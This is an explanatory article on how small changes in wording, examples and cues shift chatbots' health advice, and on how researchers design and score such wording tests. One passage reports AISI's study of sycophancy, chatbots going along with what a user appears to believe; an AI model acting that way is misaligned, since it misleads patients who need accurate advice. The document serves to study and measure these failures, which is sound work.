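# How small changes in wording and examples alter chatbots' health answers, and how this is tested

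## Why the same health question can get different answers

Two people with the same complaint can get different medical advice from a chatbot because they described it in different words. Researchers test for this by changing the wording of a health question, or the text around it, and comparing the answers. They test large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products. If a change in wording doesn't alter the medical facts, the advice should stay the same. It often does, and researchers study the cases where it doesn't.

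Many people now ask chatbots health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health reason. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Health was the most common subject among 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults shared with Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* project, and the main subject of about one in ten.

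### Two messages about a headache

One pair of messages shows the problem and why it is hard to study. In a University of Oxford-led trial, volunteers worked through medical cases written by doctors, some with a chatbot's help. Two volunteers given the same symptoms (a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light) described them to GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article from March 2026, gives both messages and both replies.

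The first volunteer wrote of "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark, quiet room, fluids, over-the-counter pain relief, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. The second volunteer had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", could not concentrate, had a stiff neck, could not stand the light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this volunteer to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, because the cause might be meningitis or a brain hemorrhage. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the case was a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of stroke with bleeding into the space around the brain, so the advice to rest could have killed a real patient.

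Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences." The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also lists very different answers to slightly different questions among the trial's findings. That describes the pair fairly, but it doesn't specify what kind of difference the small words made, and some of those words carry medical facts.

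| Detail | Message that drew "rest" | Message that drew "emergency room" | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Not mentioned | Sudden, stated twice | A medical fact |
| Severity | "Terrible" | "Worst headache ever" | Arguable |
| Neck | Stiff, cannot look down | Stiff | More detail in the first message |
| Light | Hurts the eyes | Unbearable | Mostly wording |
| Concentration | Not mentioned | Impaired | Possibly a medical fact |
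| Request | None | Asks what action to take | The question itself |

The most important difference is how fast the headache came on. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, tells clinicians to establish this. It treats a sudden severe headache, typically one that peaks within one to five minutes, as a red flag for subarachnoid haemorrhage. A doctor who heard the two accounts would have good reason to worry more about the second, and a chatbot that gives more urgent advice when the word "suddenly" appears is responding to evidence. Trouble concentrating may also count, since NICE lists new signs of altered brain function too, although its examples (reduced consciousness, seizures) are more serious.

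The first message still contained enough to justify at least a question about how the headache began, and GPT-4o's reply contained no question. Both messages include neck stiffness and sensitivity to light, which are also on NICE's list. So is limited or painful bending of the neck, which the first message describes more fully than the second. NICE asks for a high index of suspicion whenever someone has an unexplained acute severe headache. Bean similarly argued that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, and not leave users to compose the perfect description. On this account, the failure was not seeking a missing fact, which is a different fault from being swayed by style and probably needs a different remedy.

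The difference could also be due to chance, because a chatbot can give different replies to exactly the same message, and the published pair has only one reply for each message. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why the advice changed so much. Two replies are too few to determine the cause. A better controlled experiment would add "suddenly" to the first message, change nothing else, and send each version many times.

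The pair thus differs in both wording and information, and a test has to separate the two effects. When the information changes, the patient may need a different answer. When only the wording changes and the advice reverses, the two answers cannot both be right for the same patient. Users will have trouble telling which has changed, because someone who leaves out "suddenly" has no reason to think they have omitted a fact.

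### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. Early choices constrain later ones. If a reply opens by suggesting a migraine, it is far more likely to continue with advice to lie down in the dark than with advice to call an ambulance.

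The model computes these probabilities from the whole input, including spelling, tone and sentence order as well as the symptoms. No separate step first extracts the medical facts and discards the rest. Training can make a model give little weight to differences that do not matter, but it cannot guarantee that the model ignores them completely.

The software usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

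*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Take just two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks the first 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it picks the first every time. At 2 the first token's share falls to 62%.

A chatbot can word the same advice in many ways, so it helps to compare the advice rather than the exact text. Suppose that 70% of the replies to a prompt advise going to hospital and 30% advise staying home. Two people who send the same prompt will get conflicting advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If their prompts had differed by a comma, this random variation could be mistaken for an effect of the comma.

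This also explains why a trivial change in wording can matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another. A rewording that lowers the share of "hospital" replies from 99% to 95% will hardly be noticed, but the same four-percentage-point drop from 52% to 48% changes the most common answer. Whether the advice reverses depends on how much the new wording shifts the replies and on how close the model already was to an even split, so small changes are most likely to reverse the advice on borderline questions.

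Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness between repeated runs, so each version of a question gets a stable answer, but small changes in wording can still change that answer. If the reply depends on a choice between two almost equally likely tokens, a slight rewording that reverses their order will change the answer every time. At a higher temperature, the same rewording would only make one answer a little more common.

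### What the prompt contains

The *prompt* is all the text a chatbot receives before it answers: hidden instructions, examples, earlier messages, documents and the user's question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version that reorganises the guidance around five values. The table below follows the 2025 version and gives each party's role in general terms.

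| Part of the prompt | Who supplies it | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The current question | The user | Yes |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model | Yes, but the model may receive only some of them |
| System messages | The company that makes the model | Usually not |
| Developer instructions and examples | The firm that builds an app on the model | Usually not |
| Search results, retrieved documents, connected records | Software tools, drawing on other people's text | In some cases |

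A developer, such as a firm that builds a symptom checker on someone else's model, can put any sequence of messages into the prompt, including "assistant" messages that the model never generated. One way to supply worked examples is to invent a few questions and answers and format them as earlier turns in the conversation. The person who then types in a symptom doesn't see these messages.

The same question can also get a different answer when earlier messages are no longer available to the chatbot. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know. If someone mentioned a blood thinner in the first message of a very long chat and the software removed that message, the chatbot could answer without taking the drug into account.

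A chatbot may also receive personal data that the user didn't type. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let American users connect medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT can use with their permission. ChatGPT can also use "memories" from earlier health conversations. OpenAI warns that connected records may be incomplete or out of date, such as when they still list a medication the person has stopped taking. The model may therefore receive very different prompts when two people type the same sentence, or when one person types it on two different days.

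OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions in a prompt by authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority, so by default the model should ignore any commands inside them. But the ranking covers only commands, and the model still processes other text, such as praise for a useless remedy on a retrieved web page.

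Developers also want a model to respond to context as well as facts. Under the Model Spec, a model may set aside the lowest-ranking rules because of contextual cues or the user's history, even if no one asks it to. A good reply to a frightened parent will differ in tone and vocabulary from a good reply to a nurse, but if the child's symptoms are the same, both replies should reach the same conclusion about whether the child needs to be seen tonight.

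### Terms for describing a change

A *perturbation* is a small, deliberate change to a prompt, made to see whether the answer changes. One example is deleting "suddenly" from the second headache message. A *meaning-preserving rewrite* is a perturbation that keeps the question and every medically relevant fact the same, such as changing "the light hurts my eyes" to "my eyes hurt in the light". Deleting "suddenly" doesn't preserve the meaning because it removes a medically relevant fact.

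A *flip* is a change in an answer's conclusion, such as from "rest at home" to "go to the emergency room." Rewording "see your doctor" as "make an appointment with your physician" is not a flip, because the advice is the same.

Two more terms describe material that a tester, developer or user may add to the question. An *in-context example* is a sample question and answer placed in the prompt before the real question, such as "Do antibiotics cure a cold? No" before a question about antibiotics for a sore throat. Researchers call a prompt with a few such examples few-shot and one with none zero-shot. A *cue* is a phrase that points to a particular answer, such as "I think it's just a migraine" at the end of a message about a headache. That cue adds an opinion but no new symptom. "My doctor thinks it's a migraine" is harder to classify because a doctor's assessment is also information a careful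 adviser would use.

Real messages on the same topic tend to differ in several ways at once, including how the writer frames the matter, how the sentence is built and how certain the writer sounds. Controlled tests try to vary one of these while keeping the rest the same. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with what a user seems to believe. Its researchers wrote yes/no questions on four subjects, including medical topics and mental health, and turned each question into ten matched statements that varied in how certain they sounded, whose perspective they took and whether they affirmed or denied the point.

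Even prompts matched this carefully may not be equivalent. "I am convinced that this is a migraine" has the same subject matter as "Is this a migraine?", but it states a belief instead of asking a question, so on a strict reading it adds a cue and does not preserve the meaning. Such differences can be harder to spot in medical language. Many doctors treat "the worst headache ever" as a warning sign in itself, but to most people it means the same as "a terrible headache", so a tester without medical training could easily treat the two as synonyms.

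## Three readings of the evidence

Researchers broadly agree that chatbots sometimes answer a health question differently when it is reworded, but they disagree about what this means. The changed answers can be seen as a dangerous fault in the models, as a by-product of the tests, or as something that comes with putting any question into words. Few researchers fully accept any one of these readings, and the same researchers sometimes provide evidence for two.

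### A safety defect that accuracy scores hide

A medical model's accuracy score is the share of test cases it gets right, and testers usually write each case in only one way. The score therefore doesn't measure how the model's advice would change if the same patient sounded more anxious or less educated. Two models with equal scores can differ greatly in how much their advice changes. Rewording the cases can also change answers without lowering the score, since it can turn some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right.

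The best evidence is a comparison with doctors in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It found that GPT-4o scored slightly higher than physicians on cases in their original wording, but lost about ten percentage points when the patient's tone became more colourful, while the physicians' scores changed much less. If physicians can read the altered message and still give the same advice, it presumably still contains the facts that matter, so the model received them too.

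Missing knowledge cannot explain everything either. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested framing, which means asking about the same thing in positive or negative form. They supplied the same clinical trial abstracts with both forms, but "does it work?" and "does it not work?" still led to contradictory conclusions more often than the same question asked twice.

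Unlike random errors, which would spread over all users, errors that depend on writing style fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone who writes in a frightened or roundabout way probably does so every time. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) warn in *Same Illness, Different Voice* that such errors fall on the patients who sound least like a textbook. Every model they tested did worse when a case was written in a patient's voice. On this reading, a high exam score does not justify releasing a health chatbot, and its developer should first have to show that the advice stays consistent across the ways patients really write.

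### Flips that come from the tests

No research group argues the full opposing case, and some groups whose results support it would reject it. The first evidence for it comes from tests of ordinary, messy wording. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, added typing errors, swapped in sound-alike words and deleted words. Performance often held up. Deleting words did the most harm, as one would expect, because it removes information. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that rephrasing a question hardly changed most models' accuracy. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), brand names and abbreviations also made little difference, although typing errors in clinical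 terms did some harm.

Many of the changes in answers that researchers report could have causes other than small changes in wording. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Exam formats can also change answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions changed most answers, but patients do not give chatbots lettered options. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues found that much of the apparent sensitivity on general, non-medical tests came from rigid scoring software that failed to recognise correct answers in unexpected forms. Some rewritten questions also change the medical facts.

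The most direct support comes from *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined earlier tests by Gourabathina's group. It compared each change of gender or tone with a neutral paraphrase that altered a similar amount of text. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than the paraphrase, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller of two models. Almost any edit of that size had much the same effect, so the raw flips alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the models treated men and women differently.

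Byron Wallace of Northeastern University is an author of both this paper and the framing experiment. The two results are compatible, because a change in wording can have a real effect even if many claims about particular changes fail because they lack a proper comparison. If most reported flips fail for this reason, better tests are more urgent than retraining models to ignore tone.

### No wording is neutral

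In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had real patients' questions rewritten in neutral clinical language. The models' lists of possible diagnoses became shorter and more plausible, but missed more of both the likely and the dangerous conditions. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, shared by both arguments so far, that a question has a plain version whose answer can serve as the standard.

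Which list is better depends on who needs it. A parent deciding whether to drive to hospital needs to hear about the unlikely but dangerous condition, while a doctor who has already examined the child may prefer the short list. Removing the fear and the first person from the question creates another wording with its own effects, not a truer version of the question. People therefore need evidence about what each way of asking tends to produce. Li and colleagues compare such guidance to the instruction manual that buyers expect with any commercial product.

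The exchange between person and chatbot may matter more than any single phrasing. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that the two headache messages came from. Models that received the full case nearly always named a relevant condition, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Some people left out important symptoms and others didn't take up a good suggestion, and a model that answered every paraphrase identically would not have solved either problem.

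This reading has limits too. A trade-off found in today's models may not hold for better ones, which might produce a short list that still includes every dangerous condition. The idea also fits lists of diagnoses better than the headache pair, where the advice to rest had no offsetting benefit.

### Where the readings part

The meaning of a changed answer depends on whether the reworded message is medically the same as the original. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, studied triage, the decision about how urgently, and where, a person needs care. They had a language model rewrite 60 cases in patients' language, with instructions to add and remove nothing. A physician checked the results and rejected eight: four had softened the signs of urgency, two had loosened the link in time between symptoms and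 test results, one had moved the story to a relative, and one had added that the patient had no lab results. Without that check, a tester could have counted a sensible change of advice as a fault in the model.

Checking that a retelling keeps the original facts may not settle why models answer it differently. Three physicians reviewed 300 retellings for Singh and colleagues and found no fact missing or altered. Yet the versions in patients' voices were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The models made 26% more errors on the patient versions. Neither the length nor the additions seemed to explain the gap, but Singh and colleagues do not attribute it to the voice alone.

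One of their cases is hard to explain by missing information. A patient with frontotemporal dementia reports not seeing "phantoms or spirits", where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Given the patient's wording, most models chose Lewy body dementia, even though the patient had denied visual hallucinations, a defining feature of that disease.

Gourabathina and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by keeping only the cases in which most physicians gave the same advice on both versions. The models' advice still changed more than the physicians' did. They concede that getting the same yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove two messages are clinically equivalent, and Yang and colleagues doubt that any rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to keep its meaning.

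Equivalence is especially hard to judge when patients differ in how clearly they describe their symptoms. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that models diagnosed markedly better when patients gave organised, medically precise histories, while emotional tone had only modest effects. The test varied communication and was meant to keep the clinical content fixed, but a more precise description also gives the model more information. "Pain under my right ribs after fatty meals" narrows the possible diagnoses more than "tummy trouble" does, even if both patients have gallstones.

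Another dispute is how much of the variation is due to chance. To judge this, testers need a resampling baseline, which is how often the answer flips when they send the same prompt twice. This rate can be high. In *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of how models handle genetic resistance to drugs, three runs of the same prompt agreed in only 75.6% to 88.8% of cases, depending on the model. In the framing experiment, two answers to the same question agreed 76.2% of the time and answers to oppositely framed questions 72.0%, so most of the disagreement would have arisen without any change of framing. The four-point difference is small, but agreement fell in all eight models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

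An effect can also exceed chance without being specific to the words a tester changed. Yang and colleagues found that uncertain and colourful language altered answers more than resampling did in both models, but mostly no more than a neutral paraphrase did. This is close to a null result for researchers asking whether tone itself matters, but it is less reassuring for patients because harmless rewordings also change answers. In the same paper's test on exam questions, paraphrasing a single sentence flipped 14.1% of a small model's answers and 6.0% of a larger one's.

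A random flip is as bad for the patient as one caused by the wording, but the remedies differ. A developer could have the model answer several times and show the most common conclusion. That would remove much of the randomness but do little about a phrase that pushes every answer in the same direction.

The readings also differ on whether test results apply to ordinary use and current models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models four emergency cases. With the original exam-style prompt, 17% of the verdicts were not urgent enough. When the cases were written in patients' language and the models could reply freely, 50% were not urgent enough, but in every one of those apparent failures the model advised same-day care, which the scoring scale placed in its 24-to-48-hour category. The researchers do not claim that format explains all the errors, but their result makes it hard to apply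 any single failure rate to people at home.

The evidence that models cope well has the same weakness, because the tasks tested are not much like asking a chatbot whether chest pain can wait until morning. Joshi and colleagues found stable or better performance in 151 of 270 comparisons, but their tasks were to label the emotion in tweets, sort medical abstracts by disease and answer questions about clinical notes. One of their three models, BlueBERT, is not a chatbot. The Finnish study and the one on trial tables tested whether a model could find information in records it was given.

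Newer models may or may not have solved the problem. In the exam test by Yang and colleagues, the larger model flipped its answers about half as often as the smaller one. Singh and colleagues saw no such improvement with size, though their largest model was small by commercial standards. Comparing models by size is also a poor way to judge how newer models with different training would perform. Artificial tests could also understate the problem, because in the Oxford-led trial neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare.

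How much harm a flip does depends partly on whether the user can notice it. Someone who sends one message can't see what answer another wording would have produced. Even two conflicting answers may look alike side by side. Yun and colleagues found that replies to oppositely framed questions shared nearly as many citations and numbers as replies to the same question, although their conclusions clashed more often. Missing a flip may do little harm if flips occur mainly in borderline cases, where careful doctors also differ, but it could be fatal in an emergency. Advice on how to ask can help only some users, because people must first recognise that their own message is leading or incomplete, and they can't reword a developer's hidden instructions.

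Researchers assign responsibility for fixing the problem to different groups. Yun and colleagues urge the developers of health applications to test many phrasings and correct for framing before release. If the tests are largely to blame, researchers are responsible for part of the solution. Yang and colleagues want them to compare every targeted change with a paraphrase of similar size, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted replies. Because most academics cannot alter the leading models, Li and colleagues treat them as finished products and study how to use them. However, guidance on use leaves some of the work to a person who may be ill or frightened. Bean and colleagues look to developers, policymakers and regulators for tests with real users, and expect that models will first have to become more consistent.

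A developer who has a chatbot restate the patient's account in clinical prose before answering might raise its exam score but also make it more likely to overlook an emergency. When Singh and colleagues had models do this, the accuracy gap on exam questions with one right answer roughly halved. In Li and colleagues' study, a similar kind of rewriting made models more likely to leave out dangerous conditions.

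## How a wording test is built and scored

Researchers took the basic design of a wording test from metamorphic testing, a method used in software engineering. Programmers often cannot say in advance what a program's correct output is, but they may still know how two outputs should relate. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search engine, where a search for "software" should produce more results than a search for "software testing". If it produces fewer, the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct number for either search. Similarly, a tester who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient can still expect a chatbot to give the same advice when a question is reworded without changing its meaning.

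To run a wording test, a researcher picks a question, makes one change to it and checks that the medical meaning is unchanged. The researcher then sends each version to the model several times, records the conclusion of each reply and counts how often the conclusions differ. The researcher can make mistakes at any step, and many of them look just like a fault in the model.

### Choosing the question and making the change

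A wording test does not need an answer key in principle, but most testers use questions with a settled answer, such as exam questions, because the key shows which answers were wrong and whether the rewording made them better or worse. The key may no longer fit an edited question. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that after exam questions were modified, the original answer was not always the only correct one.

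The choice of questions also affects how unstable a model looks. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that answer flips caused by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions were concentrated where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. In a pair of questions where only one answer flipped, the question that flipped had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. A test full of borderline questions will therefore produce more flips than a test of easy ones, even with the same model and change.

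A model's answer can change even when the question is clear. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless text before 1,690 general-knowledge and science questions. How much the answers changed did not correlate with the questions' ambiguity, as rated by three other models, but it correlated modestly with the tested model's own uncertainty (0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

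Each rewording should change only one thing. Otherwise, testers can't tell which change affected the answer. Racharak and colleagues list several kinds of change, including synonyms, spelling errors, added demographic details and rephrased sentences, each with a rule for whether and how the answer should change. These rules are easy to get wrong. Their rule for negation is that the answer should reverse, but their example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means much the same thing, so a model that interpreted the sentence correctly would fail. They also replace "I'm so tired" with "Jane is so tired", which is harmless when the task is to label the mood of a message. In a health question, it changes who the patient is, and the physician who checked Fraile Navarro's triage cases rejected a rewrite for that reason.

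Testers commonly produce the new version in one of three ways. A template, such as "Does [treatment] help with [condition]?", makes exactly the same change in hundreds of questions, but the results can sound stilted. Swapping words from a list also takes little effort, but a general list of synonyms may include "dizzy" and "faint" as a pair when a doctor would not consider them equivalent. Language models write the most natural versions but give the tester the least control. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), the instructions for rephrasing a note range from "minimal changes" to a "substantially revised version", and either result could be called a "paraphrase" in a study.

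Models also lose and invent facts when they rewrite. Singh and colleagues had models turn case descriptions into clinical prose and checked which facts remained. The rewrites kept 96% of the facts when the original was already in a clinical voice, but only 84% and 81% for two kinds of patient voice. Some rewrites also invented details that a case report normally contains, such as an exact age. After this rewriting, accuracy was still two points lower for the patients' accounts. In the sample that the researchers audited, this difference disappeared once they allowed for the lost facts, so it came mostly from missing information rather than the patient's voice.

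### Checking that the meaning survived

A good check starts with a list of what must not change. The list in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) covers symptoms, test results, history, severity, timing, side of the body, numbers, negations and how certain each statement is. Checking against this list would have caught the missing "suddenly" in the two headache messages. The study uses a language model, told to act as a strict medical expert, to apply the list. It also uses inference software, which estimates whether one text follows from another.

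Other checks also have gaps. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses questions about whether a rewrite keeps the topic, keeps the main claim or question, and avoids adding facts, but none directly about whether a fact is missing. The study of rephrased clinical notes uses software to extract medical concepts from both versions and count those omitted or added. This would catch a lost symptom, but a simple count could miss a reversal, because "chest pain" and "no chest pain" contain the same concept.

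Clinicians can catch subtler changes, but their time is expensive, so they often check only a sample. Gourabathina's group applied a filter, based on physicians' advice, that tests the consequences of a rewrite rather than its content.

### Collecting replies and extracting the conclusion

The tester should start a new conversation for every reply, because earlier answers would otherwise become part of the prompt. Setting the temperature to zero hides how close the model was to answering differently. Sampling at a higher temperature shows how often the model gives each answer, if there are enough replies. When a model recommends hospital 80% of the time, a batch of ten replies can easily contain from six to ten that do so.

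Testers then have to reduce each reply to a conclusion. Software that looks only at fixed answer options can make accuracy seem to vary widely with wording when it barely does. Hua and colleagues tested a small model, Gemma 2, on school science questions with 12 versions of the instructions. When software scored the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model read the replies and judged whether they matched the right answer, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

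A model used as a judge makes errors too, and they don't simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers: *q*₁, the share of correct answers it accepts, and *q*₀, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is *θ*, the judge will on average report

(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)

With *q*₁ at 90% and *q*₀ at 70%, the judge overestimates the accuracy of a weak model, scoring a true 50% as 60%, and underestimates that of a strong model, scoring a true 95% as 87%.

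The judge's errors distort the score more when it looks for flips, because true flips may be rare. Suppose 4% of answers really flip, and the judge detects 90% of those but also reports a flip in 5% of the unchanged pairs. The reported flip rate will be 8.4% (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.05), more than twice the true rate, and most of the reported flips will be false. Lee and colleagues show how to correct such a score by measuring the judge's errors on a sample that people have labelled. In one of their settings, it takes about 200 labelled examples to get an uncertainty interval for accuracy that is less than ten percentage points wide, and an interval close to that width would be far too wide for a flip rate of 4%.

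The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between two models are fragile for this reason, and comparisons between two wordings have the same weakness. For example, a chatbot may answer a plainly worded message in plainer language. If the judge marks plain answers down, the test would show a loss of accuracy even when the answers to both versions were equally accurate.

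The evidence on how well models judge medical answers is mixed:

- In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments. Individual physicians, compared with their colleagues, managed 92.3%. The study does not treat this as an advantage for the software, since the physicians themselves often disagreed on the harder criteria.
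- In the Polish exam study, agreement between a model and medical experts was 0.649 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judges relied more on overlap with the wording of the reference answer, and often missed errors of context.
- In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), leading models disagreed with physicians and with one another when they scored the same responses against the same rubric. On one set of diagnostic cases, GPT-5 gave an average score of 59% where physicians gave 74%.

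These figures may be too pessimistic for wording tests, because deciding whether two replies recommend the same thing is probably easier than grading a diagnosis. But a judge still needs a rule for deciding whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" and "see a doctor this week" are the same advice, and the flip rate depends on that rule. Relying on shared wording is a particularly bad choice, because two replies can use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions.

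### What the scores measure

The *flip rate* is the number of questions whose conclusion changes, divided by the number tested. *Accuracy change* is the accuracy on the reworded questions minus the accuracy on the originals. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version. The three can give very different impressions of the same results. In this invented example, a model answers 100 yes/no questions in two wordings:

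| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong originally | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so the accuracy change is zero, but 24 answers flip and worst-case accuracy is only 68%. With more than two possible answers, the flip rate could be higher, because one wrong diagnosis can replace another without changing accuracy.

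Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. On a broad set of exam questions, meaningless text lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 2.1 points. But the chance of a correct answer to each question changed by an average of 4.6 points, up or down, and it fell by 26.2 points in the worst-affected tenth of questions. The affected questions also differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on that set, so a list of fragile questions compiled with one model is little use for testing another.

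Results that seem stable can still include many changed answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 300 questions, each asked with 12 versions of the instructions. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that the instructions hardly matter, which is fair for average accuracy. But more than a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of the hardest science questions, got a right answer with some instructions and a wrong one with others.

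Worst-case accuracy falls as the tester adds versions. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly, it will get all 12 versions right only 54% of the time, even if the wording has no effect. Scores based on different numbers of versions are therefore not comparable. A tester who searches for the most damaging wording will also get a lower score than one who picks a few versions at random.

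Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two other measures for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. *Sensitivity* describes how widely the answers to one question are spread across rewordings. If *p*ᵢ is the average share of answer *i* over all versions and there are *C* possible answers, then

sensitivity = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ / ln *C*

Sensitivity is 0 when every version of a question gets the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly divided. If 27 of 30 versions of a yes/no question get "yes" and three get "no", sensitivity is 0.47. The score is this high because it rises steeply as the first few answers differ. Sensitivity can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

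*Consistency* compares two different questions, *x* and *x*′, that have the same right answer:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ(*x*) − *p*ᵢ(*x*′)|

Suppose two patients both need emergency care. The model recommends hospital for the first in 90% of rewordings and for the second in 60%. The consistency score is then 0.7. A low score suggests that the same rewordings affect similar cases differently, which is harder to fix than a phrase that causes the same error in every case.

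Errica and colleagues tested four models on five text-classification tasks, using 30 versions of the instructions. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the random variation in replies. If replies were sampled at a higher temperature, a model that answers "yes" half the time whatever the wording would get a sensitivity of 1, even though the wording had no effect.

None of these stability measures shows whether a model is accurate. A model that always gives the same answer has a sensitivity of 0, a consistency of 1 and no flips, and a question that always gets the same wrong answer counts as stable. More accurate models tend to flip less, and accuracy and flipping were closely related in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. But a model with very low accuracy may also look stable because it has few right answers to lose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.1, whose answers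 changed little on a very hard exam although only 3.8% of them were right.

### Separating the wording from chance

When replies vary at random, the tester has to ask how much disagreement the wording adds to the disagreement that would occur anyway. For yes/no answers the calculation is short. Say the model answers "yes" with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other. One answer to each wording will disagree if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, which happens with probability

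*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

Two answers to the first wording disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two answers to the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these is the resampling baseline:

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

Subtracting the baseline from the disagreement between wordings leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², or (*p* − *q*)².

The excess disagreement is the square of the shift in advice. If the model says "yes, go to hospital" 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other, answers to different wordings disagree 26% of the time, and answers to the same wording disagree 25% of the time on average. The rewording adds only one point of disagreement, even though the model would tell about a hundred fewer people in every thousand to go to hospital. A shift of 30 points would add nine points of disagreement, and one of 50 points would add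 25.

Small gaps over a baseline therefore matter more than they appear to. In Yun's framing experiment, agreement was about four points lower between opposite framings than between repeated answers. If the conclusions were yes/no answers and the baseline covered both wordings, that gap would correspond to a typical shift of about 20 points per question in how often the chatbot says yes.

The baseline has to come from both wordings. Some testers resample only the original prompt. In the hospital example, this gives a baseline of 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and makes the rewording appear to add eight points of disagreement. If the second wording had been the original, the same answers would have given a baseline of 32%, and the rewording would have seemed to make the model six points more consistent.

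Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each unchanged question and 20 to the same question with meaningless text in front. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average through chance alone, so the comparison needed a correction. They estimated this noise from the unchanged prompt only and subtracted it. Their estimate is too low if the added text makes answers less consistent, which leaves some chance variation in the result, and too high if the text makes answers more consistent. The researchers describe the result as a correction for noise, not as an unbiased estimate of the effect.

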